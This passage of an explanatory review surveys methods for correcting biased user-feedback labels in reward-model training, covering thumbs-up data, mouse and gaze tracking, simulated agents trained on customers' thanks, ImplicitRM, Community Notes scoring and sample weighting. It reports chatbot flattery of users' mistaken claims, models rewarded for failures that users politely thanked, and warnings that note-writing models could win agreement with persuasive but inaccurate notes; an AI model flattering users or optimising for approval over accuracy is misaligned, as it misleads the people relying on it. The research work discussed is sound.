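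Even if thumbs data did push the model towards flattery, users may not have wanted it. Nie and colleagues think ChatGPT had the same problem as their own end-of-conversation bias. If they are right, people press thumbs-up because they are satisfied and about to leave, and the reply they rate happens to be full of thanks and good wishes. OpenAI's explanation is that people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. A developer could reduce the effect of timing by comparing only replies from the same point in a conversation, but this would not remove a real preference for agreement.

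OpenAI could test these explanations by retraining eight versions of the April model, with the thumbs reward, the memory changes and the newer data switched on or off in every combination. It could add a ninth trained only on thumbs from the middle of conversations. Measuring how often each version endorses a user's mistaken claim would show how much each change contributed alone and how much of the effect came from combining them. OpenAI could run the comparison on stored prompts with known answers, without releasing any of the versions.

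## Tests of methods that correct borrowed labels

Retraining a chatbot with different combinations of labels could show which labels made it worse, but it would not correct them. Researchers have tried corrections at several stages between a person reading a reply and a reward model learning from it. A developer can record how the person reads, decide which reactions to trust, estimate what users who gave no feedback thought, combine people's ratings by a different rule, or weight some training examples more heavily.

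Every method that corrects borrowed labels needs separate evidence or assumptions about what the labels should have been. The vote adjustment for Stack Exchange, for example, used readers' comments and GPT-4o. If the evidence or assumptions are wrong, the corrected labels can be wrong too.

### Recording how people read

People tend to read more of an answer they like. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied how well this behavior predicts preference. They paid workers on the job site Mechanical Turk to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics. A website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking, both ten times a second. The dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 questions. For 695 of these questions, the worker saw two replies side by side and chose the better one.

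| Information used to predict the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and replies | 55% |
| Gaze and text length | 61% |
| Mouse and text length | 63% |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% |

Mouse data was most informative for long replies, because readers had to move the pointer into the text to scroll. The 64% accuracy may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the pairs, including those they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%.

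They then trained eight small language models on the predicted choices, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the outputs from 1 to 10. Predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12 and predictions from mouse movements by 0.35. The workers' actual choices raised it by only 0.11, even though the predictions were attempts to guess those choices. The researchers attribute this to the confidence level attached to each prediction, which let training emphasise the clearest cases. Adding gaze data produced the most accurate predictions but cut the gain to 0.19.

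The test compares the predictions with the worker's stated choice. Reading behaviour can therefore substitute for a choice the developer didn't ask workers to state, but if people choose flattering replies, the predictions will favour flattery too. The method also works only on replies that somebody has read, so a developer could use it to label pairs for an ordinary reward model, but not to score new outputs directly.

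Tracking also reduces users' privacy. The workers consented, and the researchers stored no video and anonymised the workers' IDs, but the researchers warn that companies might track people's mouse or eye movements without asking. Users can cover a webcam, but they are unlikely to notice a website recording their mouse movements. Mouse data alone gave nearly all of the accuracy, so a developer would gain little from adding the camera.

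### Believing a verdict only where the user can check it

Watching users more closely doesn't help if they are wrong about the result. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this problem with small language models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Across 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year, the judge was the true outcome, the user's stated verdict, the model's own opinion, or a separate program that read the user's reaction.

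An early version of this program scored politeness as approval. In a simulated shop, a customer asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The program gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on its failure as if it were a success. Performance in three of five runs fell to almost zero on the first day, in each case after the model had trained on one to three such exchanges.

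Kongsilp's next version first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not.

| Reactions read as success | Earlier version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gives up or complains politely | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Customer plainly accepts the result | 70% | 59% |

This comparison favours the stricter version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the failure and included a nearly identical farewell in its labelling guide. In new runs, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp did not test whether having so few caused the decline.

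In a customer service simulation, the result of each task was in a database that the customer couldn't see, so a customer could sincerely thank an agent that had failed. One customer asked to cancel several flights and thanked the agent, which had not completed the job. The program that labelled conversations by the customer's thanks detected them correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on these labels, the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4% success on the final tests. Misplaced thanks can't explain the whole drop, because models trained on true outcomes also fell, to 13%. On airline tasks, which were part of the training for both groups, models trained on true outcomes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for those trained on thanks.

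Kongsilp therefore recommends learning from a user's judgment only where the user can check the result. A developer following this rule would keep a thumbs-up for code the user had run but discard one for tax advice that nobody would test until the next return was due. The developer would need to know what each user could see.

The evidence for the rule is indirect. The shop and the service desk differ in other ways besides what the customer can see, and no run used the rule as a filter. All the users were simulated, and the models were far smaller than commercial chatbots. Showing the database to half of the service customers would test the rule directly.

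### Estimating what silent users thought

Most users leave no feedback. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for missing feedback by giving each recorded action more weight the less often satisfied users take it. In the earlier example, each time a user copies the code answer counts as 1/0.5 = 2 likes, and each time a user copies the consoling reply counts as 1/0.05 = 20, so the consoling reply ranks first. Researchers have used this method with recommender systems, including in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019). But rare actions get very large weights, so a user who copies the consoling reply by accident even once adds 20 likes.

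The developer also has to know the two propensities. *Bilateral Self-unbiased Learning from Biased Implicit Feedback* (2022) lists studies that estimated them from a small set of unbiased ratings. A chatbot developer could collect such a set by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a reply, as long as nearly all of them answered.

Wang and colleagues, who described copies as the product of liking and acting, try to learn the propensities from the log itself. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts replies into four hidden groups. The last column below shows the method applied to consoling replies that nobody copied.

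| Group | Log shows a copy | Share of uncopied consoling replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, user disposed to act | Yes | 0% |
| Disliked, user disposed to act | No | 1% |
| Liked, user not disposed to act | No | 79% |
| Disliked, user not disposed to act | No | 20% |

ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates the chance that the user liked the reply, here 80%, and the other the chance that the user was disposed to act, here 5%. These estimates give the shares. For example, 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of all users like the reply but aren't disposed to act, and 96% don't copy it, so the first group makes up 76/96, or 79%, of the users who don't copy the reply.

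In the next round of training, the liking network treats each uncopied consoling reply as 79% liked and 21% disliked, and the acting network treats it as 1% likely to come from someone disposed to act. The updated networks then produce new shares, and the cycle repeats. After training, the liking network is used as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that this training is unbiased if the group shares are correct, meaning that the liking network's loss is on average what it would be if the developer knew who had liked each reply. The proof also assumes that, for a given reply, liking and acting are independent, though a delighted user is probably more likely to copy an answer than a mildly satisfied one.

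The condition about the shares is hard to meet because the shares depend on the quantity that the method is meant to estimate. Suppose both networks start at 20%. Their product is still 4%, which matches the observed copy rate. ImplicitRM would then count 17% of the uncopied replies as liked. Adding the copied replies brings the total to 20%, so the estimate doesn't change. The log contains nothing that would move it towards 80%. The networks share what they learn across many kinds of reply, which may rule out some wrong answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

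The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated replies. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of whether a reply was liked and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied reply as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
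| Best rival method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues say it did poorly because this version still treated uncopied replies as disliked. They also trained policies on several of the reward models. On a test of harmful requests, a language model judged one policy's responses safe 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best rival and 84% with the uncorrected reward model.

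However, the copying in these experiments was simulated. The researchers took replies with known ratings, split them into liked and disliked, and hid some of the likes at random. Every liked reply had the same chance of keeping its label, whether it contained code or consoled the user. The simulation therefore left out differences in how often users copy different kinds of replies, which can make raw copy rates rank replies wrongly.

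The uncorrected model's R² may therefore be low partly because all its probabilities were too low, which does less harm than a wrong ranking. The safer policies suggest that ImplicitRM improved more than just the scale of the probabilities, but they don't show that it would rank the consoling reply above the code.

The test scored ImplicitRM against the hidden ratings, but a company using it on a real log would have to rely on the method's assumptions instead. A company like Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company where several of the researchers work, could run ImplicitRM on real copies and compare its estimates with the answers of randomly chosen users.

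### Giving more weight to agreement between opponents

A developer who knew what every user thought would still have to decide how to combine conflicting opinions. The social network X faces this problem in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. These ratings determine which notes the public sees. They become borrowed labels when a developer uses them to train a model that writes notes.

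*Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the programme's former name, introduced a scoring rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints. The rule predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The fitting procedure attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and the remainder, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

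Suppose 80% of raters belong to one political camp, with f_u = 1, and 20% to the other, with f_u = −1. For simplicity, μ and i_u are zero.

| | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Average of all raters | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Note acceptable to both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A simple average ranks the partisan note higher because the larger camp has more raters. The helpfulness score gives the camps equal weight and ranks the other note higher. This weighting protects a minority from material it objects to, but it doesn't ensure that the minority gets what it needs. If only low-income students find advice about a grant helpful, the advice will score poorly under this rule too.

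The rule also depends on the model describing raters' disagreement correctly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with two dimensions of viewpoint to test whether one is enough. If raters also disagree along a second dimension that the model omits, the majority on that dimension could still dominate the score.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included X staff, proposed using the helpfulness score as a reward for a policy that writes notes. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note and calculate its score from those predictions. They did not train such a policy. They warned that one might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. To counter the blandness, they suggested also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach.

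A system of this general kind, the Community Writer, is now in use. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it drafts notes with two versions of the language model Grok, the standard model and one with extra training on Community Notes data. Other models choose the posts, reject weak drafts and delete notes that early raters dislike.

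In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters judged helpful enough to show publicly. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, partly because the system deletes unpromising notes early.

These figures don't show how much the training on ratings contributed. Careful selection of posts or early deletion could account for much of the success. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, barely describe the training. On a random 10% of posts, the system could submit one note from the standard Grok and one from the trained version. Comparing those notes would help isolate the effect of the training, but the paper doesn't report the comparison.

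The measure of success also comes from the same community as the training data, and it relies on the assumption that agreement between opponents indicates quality. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined to be entirely accurate, which supports the assumption for notes written by people. But the study predates AI writers, which may learn to win agreement without being accurate.

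Changing how ratings are combined also doesn't correct for whose notes get rated. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluated a different AI writer and found that its notes reached helpful status less often than human notes did. Its notes tended to arrive late and collect fewer ratings, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. A reward model trained on the final status could therefore learn to penalise features of late notes, much as one trained on raw forum votes can learn to favour features of early answers.

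Ratings can also improve notes without training a model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature of X in which raters suggest changes and a language model revises the note. A bad suggestion affects one note instead of everything the model writes later.

### Weighting examples to serve a trusted set

A developer with a small set of trusted judgments can use it to decide how much each borrowed label should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair its own weight:

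total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

Each pair starts with a weight of 1. After a period of training, the method calculates, for each pair, how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would have changed if that pair had been given slightly more weight. It lowers the weight of pairs that would have increased the loss, raises the weight of pairs that would have reduced it, and repeats the process.

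The researchers, some of whom work at the company behind LMArena, applied this method to 155,577 LMArena votes. One trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and coding. Qualified annotators had judged some of these pairs, and the others had answers checked for correctness. On a separate test set of the same kind, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. This is roughly the change in loss if a model went from giving the better reply a 52% chance on every pair to giving it a 57% chance. The small reward model therefore remained unsure about most pairs.

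Weighting also helped with other faults in the data. When the team added votes that LMArena had flagged as coming from bots or saboteurs, weighting undid the damage in almost every mixture. The team also combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Without weights, the mixture did worse than the human votes alone, but with weights it did better than either source alone.

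Learning the weights takes a lot of compute, but developers can reuse them. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with up to 7 billion. The team also trained a formula that computes a pair's weight from its text, and the formula worked on votes not used in its training.

Driss and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is unknown. Their test sets also came from the same sources as the trusted sets, so the results show that weighting makes a reward model agree with the people who supplied the trusted labels. If those people prefer long answers, weighting will give more weight to votes for long answers. One trusted set consisted of LMArena votes on specialist questions, so it could not correct a taste that all LMArena visitors share.

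The method can't reverse a label either, because the weights can't be negative. If nearly every vote on refusals favors the chatbot that complied, weighting can at most ignore those votes. Movva and colleagues went further and flipped the labels, using their own view of safety as the standard.

### How cheaper practices compare

Discarding doubtful pairs is simpler than learning a weight for each one. Driss and colleagues compared weighting with three methods that estimate each pair's value for the trusted set and keep only the best pairs. Weighting reduced the loss from about 0.68 to 0.578, and the best filter reduced it to 0.619, about 60% of the improvement from weighting. When the filters kept only a small share of the pairs, the remaining votes increasingly favoured longer replies, so a strict filter can introduce bias.

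Those filters still needed a trusted set. Cruder filters, such as SHP's advice to keep pairs with a large score ratio, rely on a big lead being a sign of quality, which herding can undermine.

Developers can also train on borrowed labels first and purpose-made labels afterwards, which worked well in WorldPM. This approach treats the purpose-made labels as the standard and requires no estimate of who stayed silent or why. *LLUMI* (2026) applies it to mental health support, training a model on Reddit votes and then on human evaluations. It also uses pairs in which a popular human comment is ranked above the model's own reply, which could teach the model to sound like a Reddit user as well as to be supportive.

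Later training on purpose-made labels may not remove every bias a model learned from borrowed ones. In a simplified mathematical model, Driss and colleagues prove that later training on a small trusted set can leave part of a bias in place, while using the same set to select the original examples removes it. The proof assumes that the search finds the best selection and that there are enough correctly labelled examples to choose from. In their experiments, combining the two uses worked best. For every size of trusted set they tried, test loss was lowest when they used only 250 pairs to weight the original examples and trained on the rest.

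The easiest precaution is to give the borrowed signal little influence, as Meta did when it chose the moderate weight on predicted hearts. This reduces the damage from bad labels and the benefit of good ones by the same factor, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Even a small reward for saying goodbye still encourages a chatbot to say it too often. To choose the weight, Meta had to measure the loss in helpfulness, which it did with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.
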